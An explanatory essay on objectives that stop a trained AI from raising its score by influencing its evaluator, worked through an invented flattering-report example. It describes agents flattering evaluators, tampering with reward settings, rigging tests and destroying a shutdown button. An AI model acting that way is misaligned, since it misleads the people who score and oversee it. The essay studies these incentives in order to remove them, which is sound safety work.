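# Scoring an AI by an evaluator who saw its actions but was not influenced by them

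## The evaluator who saw everything and was changed by nothing

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") takes actions, each action earns a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. Where nobody can write down a formula for good work, as with an essay or a piece of advice, the score usually comes from an evaluator, who may be a person or a second model standing in for one. The weakness of this arrangement is that the agent can raise its score by changing the evaluator as well as by doing better work.

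One family of remedies changes what the score measures. The agent receives the score that the evaluator would have given if they had seen everything the agent did but had not been changed by it. The evaluator has to see the agent's actions because they would otherwise have no basis for judging them. But this unchanged evaluator is imaginary, and it is not obvious that the description specifies a definite person or score.

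### When flattery pays

Experiments suggest that a chatbot can change people and please them at the same time. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users. In the first, participants read about a hypothetical quarrel and then a chatbot's reply. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed their conduct or did not. People who got the affirming replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the hypothetical case and 25% in the real one, and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies' quality about 9% higher.

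So the same replies shifted people's judgement and won better marks, but those comparisons don't show whether the first caused the second. A participant might mark up a flattering reply because it changed their view of the quarrel, or just because it was pleasant to read. A remedy that removes only the change of view would leave any effect of pleasantness on the marks.

Flattery does not always help an agent either, and how much it helps depends on how strong it is and on the reader. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions and had people discuss policy or revise emails with it. The version told to put accuracy above agreement held on to correct answers far better under pressure, but users found it less respectful and less satisfying. The versions told to flatter, however, were rated no higher than the model with no special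 instructions, and they changed people's opinions no more often. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings rose as replies went from critical to mildly affirming, then fell once the replies became openly sycophantic.

### Taking the evaluator's change out of the score

One way to limit the damage is to shorten the agent's horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do this in *MONA* by training an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be. This removes the incentive to use early steps to rig a later score, for instance by writing very easy tests and then code that passes them. They acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the rater about the current step. An agent that hands in a report and collects a score takes only one step, so shortening its horizon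 doesn't remove that incentive.

Another approach is to make the agent ignore its own influence on how it is scored. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalizes Chris Olah's idea of an agent that pursues reward while ignoring any effect its actions have on reward through one specified route, such as rewriting the program that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works through a related design in a small grid world, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and its designers want only diamonds. Two settings on the floor determine the reward for each kind of object. They start out wrong, and visiting the user's square corrects them, but the agent can also flip them by standing on them. An ordinary agent makes both settings positive and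 collects everything. The redesigned agent predicts what the settings would have been if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy (go to the user and stay there). It optimizes for those predicted settings, so it gathers diamonds.

The trick looks easy in the grid world because the reward function is a separate object. We can take the function from the imagined history and apply it to the rocks and diamonds that are actually in the goal area. It is harder to separate a human reader's standards from their knowledge of the work, because the same reading that informs them about the work also affects their standards.

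*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the general case in terms of delicate states, which are parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be one, and an evaluator's standards also fit the description. The paper's path-specific objective scores an action as if the delicate state were what it would have been under some default action. An agent optimizing that score has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state, meaning it has no reason to influence that state in order to raise its score.

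### What "would have" means in a causal model

These proposals depend heavily on the words "would have", which are usually made precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and of background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting, provided someone has connected the gas. The flame equals the gas level, provided someone presses the igniter. The meat cooks according to the flame, provided it is on the grill.

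Background conditions are the inputs that the model takes from outside and does not explain, such as the position of the knob. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which all the randomness is in the background conditions. Their values determine every other variable, so probability comes in only through uncertainty about those values.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose the knob is at high and someone intervenes to set the flame to low. The meat comes out rare, while the gas level stays high, because the intervention changes the effects of the flame but not its causes. One can picture the intervention as an outside process that overrides the normal mechanism or, following the philosopher David Lewis, as a small miracle.

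Intervening is different from observing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. The first treatment is the better of the two, but only the youngest two fifths of patients can recover with it. None of the patients who receive it recover, so it looks worthless in the clinic's records. If someone intervened to give it to every patient, 40% would recover.

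The potential response $Y_x$ is the value Y takes under the intervention do(X = x), with the background conditions held the same. Potential responses can also be nested. Carey and colleagues consider a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance and, through it, test results. They define the test results that would follow if the lecture were held in person but attendance were what it would have been online. This is a nested counterfactual because one variable, attendance, takes the value it would have had under a different action from the one the rest of the model receives.

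This is different from holding a variable at a fixed level, as an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) shows. A patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works for him only with aspirin. The drug works if we fix the aspirin at some positive dose, but it does nothing if we hold the aspirin at what he would have taken without the drug, which is none. Only the second calculation requires knowing how much aspirin this patient would have taken.

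### A plain report and a flattering one

We will use an invented example from here on. An agent submits either a plain report or a flattering one, and an evaluator scores it. Of the possible evaluators, 80% are careful readers, who become lenient if the report flatters them and are otherwise strict. The other 20% are skimmers, who are always strict.

```
               report (A)
              /          \
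             v            v
   standards (Z) ------> score (Y)
             ^            ^
              \          /
           reader's type (U)
```

Each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects directly. The report reaches the score by two routes: straight there, because the evaluator scores what is on the page, and by way of the evaluator's standards. The reader's type is the background condition. It enters two equations at once, since it governs both how a reader responds to flattery and what marks the reader gives. (Carey and colleagues' definition, in which every variable has its own independent background variable, would require treating type as an ordinary variable instead.)

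The equation for standards sets Z to "lenient" if the report is flattering and the reader is careful, and to "strict" otherwise. The equation for the score is easiest to read as a table.

| Reader | Share | Plain report, strict | Flattering report, strict | Flattering report, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Skimmer | 20% | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A strict careful reader thinks less of the flattering report, perhaps because the compliments take up space that findings should have had. A lenient one gives it 9. (A complete model would also need a mark from a lenient careful reader for a plain report, but that can stay blank for now.)

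The ordinary expected scores average over the two kinds of reader, each with the standards they really end up with:

- Plain report: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2
- Flattering report: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6

An agent that maximizes its expected score will therefore flatter. Training can make flattery much more likely even if the agent never reaches the maximum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a standard formula, in which ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the response's reward and β is the strength of optimization. If an agent starts out flattering half the time and the two expected scores are used as rewards, it flatters about 92% of the time after training with β = 1.

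The remedy uses a different number, the score a flattering report would get from someone who read it and stayed strict. This is the nested counterfactual $Y_{\text{flattering},\,Z_{\text{plain}}}$. It is the output of the score equation when the inputs are the flattering report and the standards the same reader would have had after a plain one. In this example, every reader is strict after a plain report, so simply fixing the standards at strict gives the same result.

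Skimmers pose no difficulty, because they stay strict even after reading a flattering report, and they give it a 7. Careful readers stay strict only if they read the plain report, whereas the flattering one makes them all lenient. The table lists a 4 for a careful reader who reads the flattering report and stays strict, but no actual reader can give that score. It would take someone who noticed the flattery well enough to mark the report down for it, but whose standards stayed where a plain report would have left them.

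There are four main views of that reader. The first is that the causal model always settles the question, because its equations give a score for any combination of report, standards and reader, even one that never occurs. The second accepts the score of 4 only if someone could intervene to show a careful reader the flattering report while preventing it from influencing the reader's standards. The third is that the supposed world is incoherent, because the same reader would have to both respond to the flattery and not respond to it. The fourth keeps every causal law and changes the past instead (a backtracking counterfactual), so if a reader saw the flattery and stayed strict, something about the reader or the circumstances must have been different beforehand.

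## The view that the causal model always gives an answer

On the first view, the careful reader's 4 simply comes from the score equation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has defended this view at length, and the AI proposals later borrowed their construction from his *Direct and Indirect Effects*.

### Cutting paths instead of fixing variables

Pearl wanted to measure the part of an effect that travels along chosen causal paths. In a fuller version of his aspirin example, patients take the aspirin because the drug gives them headaches. The manufacturer wonders whether the drug would still work if a new version no longer caused headaches. To find out, it needs to remove only the drug's contribution to headaches from the model. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would also remove the headaches people get for other reasons.

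Pearl's solution is to let the variables vary and edit what each equation receives:

1. Choose a reference action and, for given background conditions, work out the value that every variable would take under it.
2. Mark each arrow in the causal diagram as kept or cut, which sorts the inputs of every equation into two groups.
3. Give each cut input its value under the reference action. Let each kept input take whatever value the new calculation produces.
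4. Recompute all the variables under the new action, causes before effects. The path-specific effect is the resulting outcome minus the outcome under the reference action.

The background conditions stay the same throughout, so the comparison concerns a single individual.

Pearl illustrates this with a model in which X affects Z, X and Z both affect W, and Z and W both affect Y. He isolates the path X → Z → W → Y. Suppose that z = x, w = z + x and y = z + 2w, with x = 0 as the reference, so all the variables start at 0. Raising x to 1 along all paths gives z = 1, w = 2 and y = 5. Along the chosen path alone, z is still 1. The equation for W uses the new z but the old x, so w = 1 + 0 = 1. The equation for Y uses the new w but the old z, so y = 0 + 2 = 2. The effect along this path is 2, compared with a total effect of 5.

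In that calculation, Z enters one equation as 1 and another as 0. Within the construction, this only means that the two equations have different inputs, and the calculation still works. It is odd if you picture a physical system, because Z seems to have two values at once. Pearl even suggests that choosing which signals reach a mechanism is more fundamental to causation than setting its output.

### From a measure to an objective

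Farquhar and colleagues turn this measure into something an agent can maximize. They consider a task that unfolds in steps and divide the state of the world into the delicate state, Z, and a robust state, S, which covers everything else. To evaluate one action, a, they assume that the agent will follow some policy π afterwards, which leaves only the present decision open. They then choose a default action, $\bar a$, and a set of kept arrows, G′. The path-specific objective is the path-specific effect (SE) of taking a instead of $\bar a$ on the total reward, $\mathcal{U}$:

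$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U},\varepsilon)$$

Here ε stands for the background conditions.

They cut the arrows to the later delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state. Cutting the arrows from the robust state matters because the agent can also influence the delicate state indirectly. For example, a very long report might wear down an evaluator's standards by adding to their workload, even if it contains no flattery. If the workload is part of the robust state, cutting only the arrows from the agent's actions would not remove that influence.

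Their Proposition 1 states what the objective amounts to once those arrows are gone. Apart from an additive constant, it equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

This is the total reward when the agent takes action a but the delicate state has the values it would have had under the default action.

The proof is to recompute the total reward after the cuts. The agent's actions can then no longer affect Z, so every equation that uses Z receives Z's default value, while the other inputs are computed as usual. This gives the expression above. The constant is there because Pearl's definition subtracts the outcome under the default action. That outcome is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so dropping the constant doesn't change which action scores best. Choosing a different default action can change which one scores best, and the choice also raises other problems.

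### Scoring the two reports again

If the plain report is the default, the standards are always strict. The plain report still scores 6.2, but the flattering report now scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6.

An agent that maximizes this objective therefore writes plainly. The flattering report's path-specific effect, with the default outcome subtracted, is −1.6, because the report loses two points with each careful reader and none with skimmers.

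The same calculation works for one known reader. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes three steps for working out what would have happened given what did happen. Suppose an evaluator has just given the flattering report a 9. The first step, abduction, uses this evidence to update the background conditions. Only careful readers give a 9, so this reader is careful. The second step, action, edits the model. Here, it gives the score equation the standards this reader would have had after a plain report. The third step, prediction, solves the edited model, which gives a score of 4.

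The counterfactual keeps the careful readers in and changes their standards. Searching the records for evaluators who read the flattering report and stayed strict selects a different group, all of them skimmers, whose average mark is 7.

### Why the incentive disappears

The definition of an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also uses a nested counterfactual. It keeps the action chosen by an optimal policy but gives one variable the value it would have had under some other action. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over that variable if, for every optimal policy, some such change alters the expected utility.

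With ordinary scores, the agent's best action is to flatter, which gives an expected score of 8.6. If we keep the flattering report but use the standards that would have followed a plain report, the expected score drops to 4.6. The agent gains four points by influencing the standards, so it has an incentive to control them.

We can apply the same test to the edited model, where the standards come from the default action whatever the agent submits. The best action is the plain report, which scores 6.2. If we swap in the standards that would have followed a flattering report in this model, they are still strict and the score is still 6.2, so the incentive is gone.

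Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An instrumental control incentive over a variable is possible only if the causal diagram has a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Otherwise, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the utility. Removing every path from the agent's action to the delicate state therefore removes the incentive, whatever the exact equations are.

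It also doesn't matter much, for this purpose, whether the designers have the default standards right. Farquhar and colleagues discuss several rough ways of estimating them and accept that the estimates will sometimes be inaccurate. But none of the estimates depends on what the agent does, so even an agent trained with a bad one has no reason to change the evaluator, though it may well learn to meet the wrong standards.

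The result concerns only the agent's reasons for influencing the evaluator, so the influence itself can remain. If a flattering report were also better on its merits, the agent would submit it, and real readers would become lenient as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that their agent can be seen as not *intending* to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. It also shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The cuts therefore rule out intention too, at least for an agent that actually optimizes in the edited model.

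### A mark that no reader gives

So far the calculation has used the 4 like any other number. The definition of a structural causal model allows this, because each equation must give an output for every combination of its inputs, including those the other equations never produce.

In the report example, two reports, two sets of standards and two types of reader make eight combinations. Real readers produce only half of them:

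| Reader | Report | Standards | Mark | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Plain | Strict | 6 | Yes |
| Careful | Plain | Lenient | Left blank | No |
| Careful | Flattering | Strict | 4 | No |
| Careful | Flattering | Lenient | 9 | Yes |
| Skimmer | Plain | Strict | 7 | Yes |
| Skimmer | Plain | Lenient | Left blank | No |
| Skimmer | Flattering | Strict | 7 | Yes |
| Skimmer | Flattering | Lenient | 7 | No |

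With the plain report as the default, the objective uses the four strict rows. Three of them occur. The fourth, the careful reader's entry of 4, does not, but it covers 80% of the readers and determines what the agent does. If that entry were above 6, the agent would choose the flattering report.

Someone who holds this view will say that equations always cover cases that never occur. In *On the First Law of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2014) compares structural equations to familiar scientific ones, such as the equation relating a spring's length to the weight hanging from it. That equation covers weights that nobody will ever hang from the spring. His "first law" defines a potential response, and he argues that it lets a small model of this kind generate every conceivable counterfactual, including nested ones.

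The economist Guido Imbens objected in the comments that writing down the equations is the hard part. He prefers to start from potential outcomes, such as how much a firm would produce with each amount of labour, and then model the firm's choice of labour as depending on all of them. Pearl replied that this production function is itself a structural equation. They disagree about where to begin and how easily one can get the equations right, but Imbens does not argue that a complete set of equations would leave some counterfactual without a value.

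This success is fairly limited. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a fully specified model determines the joint distribution of all its counterfactuals, but that this definition provides neither a formula for estimating them from data nor an experiment that measures them. On the first view, the 4 has a definite value in the model, but this doesn't show how anyone could find out whether 4 is the right value.

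Suppose there are no skimmers, so all evaluators are careful. Then nobody who reads the flattering report stays strict, and the average mark from readers who stay strict is undefined because there are no marks to average. The counterfactual score is still 4, compared with 6 for the plain report and the 9 that readers actually give the flattering report. The careful reader's 4 never came from the skimmers, so removing them doesn't change it.

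### Changing one equation at a time

The view also assumes modularity, which means that we can change how one variable is determined while leaving every other equation as it was. In the example, this means that we can prevent the flattery from affecting a reader's standards without altering how that reader's mark depends on the report and the standards.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes modularity as foundational to the study of causality. A causal model breaks the joint probability of all the variables into factors, each of which is the probability of one variable given its direct causes. A modular intervention replaces one or a few of those factors and leaves the rest unchanged. Without modularity there would be no do-calculus, the set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from other information.

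Real systems are not always modular. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of the body's response to a virus. One equation might describe how the immune system reacts to exposure, but the immune system can adapt and change that reaction without outside intervention. The equation is supposed to describe one part of a system, but it then depends on that system's history. Systems that adapt to being manipulated can also violate modularity.

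Evaluators may well be systems of this kind. Suppose that only distraction keeps a careful reader strict when flattered. A distracted reader might also fail to notice that compliments have replaced findings, and so give the report a 7, as a skimmer would. The flattering report would then score 7 with everyone and beat the plain report's 6.2. An agent scored by distracted readers would flatter, even though their standards never changed.

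A defender would reply that distraction is a different intervention, because it changes the score equation as well as the standards. If attention matters, it belongs in the model as a variable. The expanded model then has a value for the score that a careful reader with strict standards and ordinary attention would give the flattering report.

This reply works as long as standards and marking are separate mechanisms at some level of detail. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that they are. If "strict standards" is just another name for how a person marks, there is no second equation to leave unchanged. The model would still produce a number, but it would describe an evaluator whose standards and marking can change separately, which no real evaluator's can.

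### Why defenders see nothing special here

One objection to the 4 is that it takes the report from one situation and the standards from another, incompatible one. Defenders reply that ordinary interventions do much the same. In the gas grill example, the gas is on high and someone sets the flame to low. The flame's own equation implies a high flame, so keeping that equation while adding the low flame would produce a contradiction. Pearl (2013) notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to his definition of counterfactuals in 1966, but could not resolve this contradiction because they had no operation for wiping out the equation. Once the equation is removed, the flame can be low while the gas is on high, and the remaining equations are consistent. Similarly, removing the equation that makes a reader's standards depend on flattery allows the reader to be flattered and still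 apply strict standards.

Nesting adds no new ingredient either. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) proves an "unnesting" theorem, by which any nested counterfactual can be rewritten using only counterfactuals without nesting. For the flattering report it gives

$$P(Y_{\text{flattering},\,Z_{\text{plain}}}=y)=\sum_z P(Y_{\text{flattering},\,z}=y,\; Z_{\text{plain}}=z)$$

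Each term on the right is the share of readers who would have standards z after a plain report and would give a mark of y if an intervention set the report to flattering and the standards to z. All readers would have strict standards after a plain report. If an intervention set the report to flattering and the standards to strict, 80% of readers would give a mark of 4 and the other 20% a mark of 7, so the average is again 4.6.

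Two statements about what the same reader would do under different suppositions can both be true, though Pearl admits that such pairs may look contradictory because they refer to different actions. For example, a glass on a shelf would break if someone dropped it and would stay whole if nobody did. Critics of the imagined score have to explain why pairing such statements is acceptable for the glass but not for the evaluator.

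Courts already ask questions with this structure. Pearl cites an American ruling on employment discrimination, in which the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" includes the employee's qualifications, which race might have affected through schooling. The court imagines the employer seeing a different race, but keeps the employee's actual qualifications. Likewise, the path-specific objective changes the report that the evaluator sees but keeps the standards that would have followed the default report.

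Defenders don't think they need to say how anyone would keep the reader strict. Pearl (2018) argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that an intervention in a causal model is independent of the means of bringing it about. We can't change the pressure in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but we can still talk about how pressure affects the ride. Several epidemiologists reject this argument for variables that nobody can set directly.

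In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) recognizes that a value can be well defined in a model without describing anything in the world. His example is a model whose number of variables is prime, which is a fact about the model and hardly a feature of reality. He defends interventions on variables we can't control by arguing that we can use them to learn about interventions we can carry out. If smoking had no effect on cancer, for instance, raising cigarette taxes could not reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

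The imagined score is useful in practice because it ranks the agent's possible reports. An agent can be trained on 4.6 instead of 8.6 even if no evaluator will ever be in the situation that 4.6 describes. But the score is useful for this only if the careful reader's 4 is a fact about careful readers, not just a number someone entered to complete the table.

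## What the evaluator is imagined to have reacted to instead

The flattering report scored 4.6 because the default was a plain report, which leaves every reader strict. An evaluator who doesn't react to the real report must still have some standards. If designers choose a different default, they are imagining a different evaluator, who may rank the reports differently.

To see this, suppose a lenient careful reader gives a plain report a mark of 8, which fills an entry that has been blank so far. From here on, suppose also that every evaluator is careful. The table shows the average mark each report gets from the readers that each default would produce.

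| Default behaviour | Imagined readers who are lenient | Plain report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | None | 6 | 4 |
| Plain or flattering, with equal chance | Half | 7 | 6.5 |
| Always flattering | All | 8 | 9 |

The flattering report scores higher when the default flatters more than two thirds of the time. An agent that optimizes for the last row has no reason to influence the evaluator, but it still flatters because its imagined evaluator is already lenient and likes flattery.

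### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the missing state.

| Baseline | The evaluator's imagined standards | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | Those that would develop if a trusted default policy acted from now on | A policy worth trusting, and a good simulation of the whole system |
| Natural drift | Those that an assumed rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how standards tend to change without the agent |
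| Frozen state | Those the evaluator has at the start | A record of those standards, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice. The redesigned grid-world agent uses one, as does an agent whose default is always to submit a plain report. If the evaluator is human, though, the designers may have to simulate a person spending months reading reports that were never written.

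Freezing the evaluator is much less demanding. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline, since people routinely change their preferences and not all of those changes are unwanted. For example, an evaluator might learn from one report to spot a common statistical error, but the frozen version would keep giving full marks to reports that contain it.

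Freezing an evaluator's preferences can also preserve damage already done to them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The system leaves Bob alone if its designers record his preferences before this happens, but if they record them afterwards, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him a conspiracy theorist, and to push him back if he recovers.

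Freezing also doesn't always remove the reason to change someone. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves the original Derek encourages him to become a poet, and so changes him into someone who is unhappy with the result.

Designers could freeze the state again at each decision, at whatever it is by then. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' test environments, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. The agent plans as if the person will stay there, so it has no reason to push them into the river. A version that acts at random a tenth of the time sometimes pushes them in by accident, and then takes the short path. Likewise, if the agent flattered an evaluator by accident, it would plan as if the evaluator were lenient from then on.

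What the designers leave unfrozen also matters. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, imagine a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger one who uses an expensive mace. The new player overrates the mace afterwards, but has also learned how to use it. Suppose the designers restore the player's original rating of the mace but keep the new knowledge. Because the rating and the knowledge change together in all the data, the agent may have learned to predict purchases from the knowledge alone. If so, it keeps promoting the mace just as it would have without the freeze.

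Natural drift avoids holding people to their old views, but someone has to decide what "natural" means. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally use the preferences people would develop if they could see and digest everything available. No one can do that, so the researchers substitute a recommender that shows items at random. But even random recommendations shifted users' preferences somewhat in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a recommender, where users become more interested in whatever they see.

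Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that this baseline rules out an AI helping someone improve beyond where they would have ended up without it. It doesn't help Derek either, because without the system he would still want to be a poet.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three baselines in that simulation. Each slowed the change in users' preferences by a similar amount compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two.

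### A second draw from the agent's own policy

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor's proposal, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, takes the default from the agent's own behaviour. Let d be a probability distribution over the agent's actions. Draw a report A from d and let the evaluator's standards, Z, respond to it. Then draw a separate report, A′, from a candidate distribution d′, and have an evaluator with those standards mark it. The candidate's value is the average mark, Y:

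$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\right],\quad A\sim d,\;\; Z\sim P(Z\mid do(A)),\;\; A'\sim d',\;\; Y\sim P(Y\mid do(A'),do(Z))$$

A distribution d is optimal if it is one of the best candidates when it also supplies the default:

$$d\in\arg\max_{d'} v_d(d')$$

This is a fixed-point condition. Given an evaluator who has reacted to the agent's usual behaviour, the agent can't do better by behaving differently.

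With finitely many actions, at least one such d exists. The value $v_d(d')$ is a weighted average of the values of single actions, so any mixture of best candidates is also a best candidate. The value also changes continuously with d, so a limit of best candidates is a best candidate for the limiting default. These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some d is a best candidate for itself.

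The solution may have to be random. Taylor illustrates this with an agent that can do four things: shut down, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (which leads humans to press the button), or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, the agent earns a point per paperclip. If someone does, it earns 10 for shutting down, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and nothing for the other two.

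No single action is a fixed point. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and with the button up the agent would rather make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, humans press the button, and it would then rather shut down. The only solution is to do each half the time. The objective then gives the agent 5 points, but it actually earns 0 whichever action it takes, because the button is always in the wrong position for that action. One benefit is that the agent has no reason to destroy the button, even though doing so would actually have earned it 9 points.

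The report example has the opposite problem, which is too many solutions. If the agent always writes plainly, the imagined readers are strict and plain reports score higher, 6 to 4. If it always flatters, the imagined readers are lenient and flattering reports score higher, 9 to 8. Flattering two thirds of the time is also a fixed point, because both kinds of report then score about 7.3.

Armstrong (2016), in *Games for factoring out variables*, shows that the solutions are the symmetric Nash equilibria of a two-player game. In the report example, one player would choose the report that sets the standards and the other would choose the report that gets the mark. He suggests that if there are several equilibria, the agent may as well pick the one with the highest expected utility, which in this example is constant flattery. The agent would then be choosing flattery partly because it makes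 readers lenient, which is the influence the objective was supposed to ignore.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built a training method around two separate draws. The agent samples an action a and a query k independently from its current policy, π. It carries out a, asks the evaluator about k, and learns only from the answer about k. Carrying out a may tamper with the feedback and add some amount c to the answer. If δ(k) is the evaluator's honest approval of k, the average policy update is

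$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\nabla\log\pi(k)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last factor is always zero, so the tampering cancels out. In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained in the standard way learned to tamper, while agents trained by this method avoided it.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. If leniency added five points to any report, flattery would score two points lower than plain writing with every reader, and writing plainly would be the only fixed point. In the example, leniency adds five points to the flattering report but only two to the plain one, which allows constant flattery to sustain itself.

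### Credit for a mismatch that never happens

Stuart Armstrong responded to the proposal with a small example. An agent outputs a bit, 0 or 1. An opponent sees it and outputs its own bit. The agent earns 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The opponent always copies the agent, so the real payoff is always 0.

Olah and Taylor's objective leaves out the agent's effect on the opponent. If the agent outputs 1 with probability p, the imagined opponent's bit is a separate draw that is also 1 with probability p. Outputting 0 therefore scores p on average, and outputting 1 scores 1 − p. Whenever these differ, the agent would do better by always choosing the less common bit, so the only fixed point is p = ½. The coin-flipping agent scores 0.5 under this objective, although it can never receive that reward.

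Half a point is a small error, but *Games for factoring out variables* shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the agent loses 100 points if the bits match and gains 101 if they differ, and it can also take a safe action that actually loses 1 point. Against the imagined opponent, flipping a coin is worth (101 − 100)/2 = 0.5 and the safe action is worth 0. So the agent flips the coin, the real opponent copies the result, and the agent loses 100 points every time.

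In the discussion, one reader replied that two players who randomized independently really would earn a half, so the mistake was to assume access to independent randomness. Armstrong answered that there is only one agent, and that the second player is a fiction used to leave out the effect. In the real world, both "players" always make the same move.

Something similar could happen with an evaluator who tires of a style while reading it. If the imagined evaluator has tired of the style in a different draw of the agent's actions, the objective rewards the agent for varying its style at random. But the real evaluator tires of whichever style they are reading, so the variation doesn't help.

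### The coin the agent has already seen

In an example from the comments on the proposal, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, humans press a button if the coin landed heads and leave it alone if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth α if they press the button, a staple is worth β if they don't, and any other combination is worth nothing.

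An agent that makes a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails earns (α + β)/2 on average. But the objective takes the button's position from a separate run of the world, with a new toss of the coin. The imagined button therefore has an even chance of being down, whatever the agent has seen:

$$v=\tfrac12\left(\alpha\,P(\text{paperclip})+\beta\,P(\text{staple})\right)$$

With α = 3 and β = 2, always making paperclips scores 1.5 and following the coin scores 1.25. So the agent makes paperclips every time and actually earns 1.5 on average, when it could have earned 2.5 by following the coin.

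People who discussed the example disagreed about whether this is a fault. Some thought the agent was behaving as intended, because the coin matters only because of the button, and the designers wanted the agent to ignore the coin's effect through the button. Others thought an agent should be able to respond to news about the button without trying to influence it. For example, if the agent sees people reaching for the off switch, we might want it to finish safely and limit any harm. The second view seems more convincing to me as a standard for evaluators, since an evaluator's standards can also be news to the agent.

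The agent loses this information because the formula draws the background conditions again. Pearl's nested counterfactual keeps them the same, so if the coin landed heads, the button is also down in the imagined case. Farquhar and colleagues' baselines also start from the present state. Under any of them, an agent that learned its evaluator had just complained about padded reports could take the complaint into account.

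### Keeping the two distributions apart

Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, proposes an alternative with two separate distributions over actions. The agent optimizes one of them. The other stays as it is and determines how likely each state of the evaluator is. Given the evidence so far, e, the agent picks the action a that maximizes

$$\sum_z P(z\mid e)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,z,e]$$

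This removes the action's causal influence on the evaluator and needs no fixed point. But P(z | e) still depends on an assumption about what the agent does, and Armstrong concedes that there may be no natural assumption to use. (LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent treats its choice as unable to affect other agents, uses the agent's prior over its own actions.) The rule also has a loophole involving lotteries.

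The more the assumed behaviour differs from the agent's real behaviour, the less the imagined evaluator resembles the real one. Suppose the default is to act at random, and humans never press the shutdown button on an agent that does so. The agent is then confident that nobody will press the button, so it makes no effort to check whether somebody has. Armstrong suggests updating on everything the agent has actually done and assuming random behaviour only for the present action. The agent would then start checking once it had done something that might make people press the button. A commenter pointed out that the designers would still need a default for all the agent's later actions.

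Using the agent's real policy as the default avoids that mismatch but requires finding a fixed point. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the standard convergence guarantees for training don't apply if the imagined state depends on the current policy.

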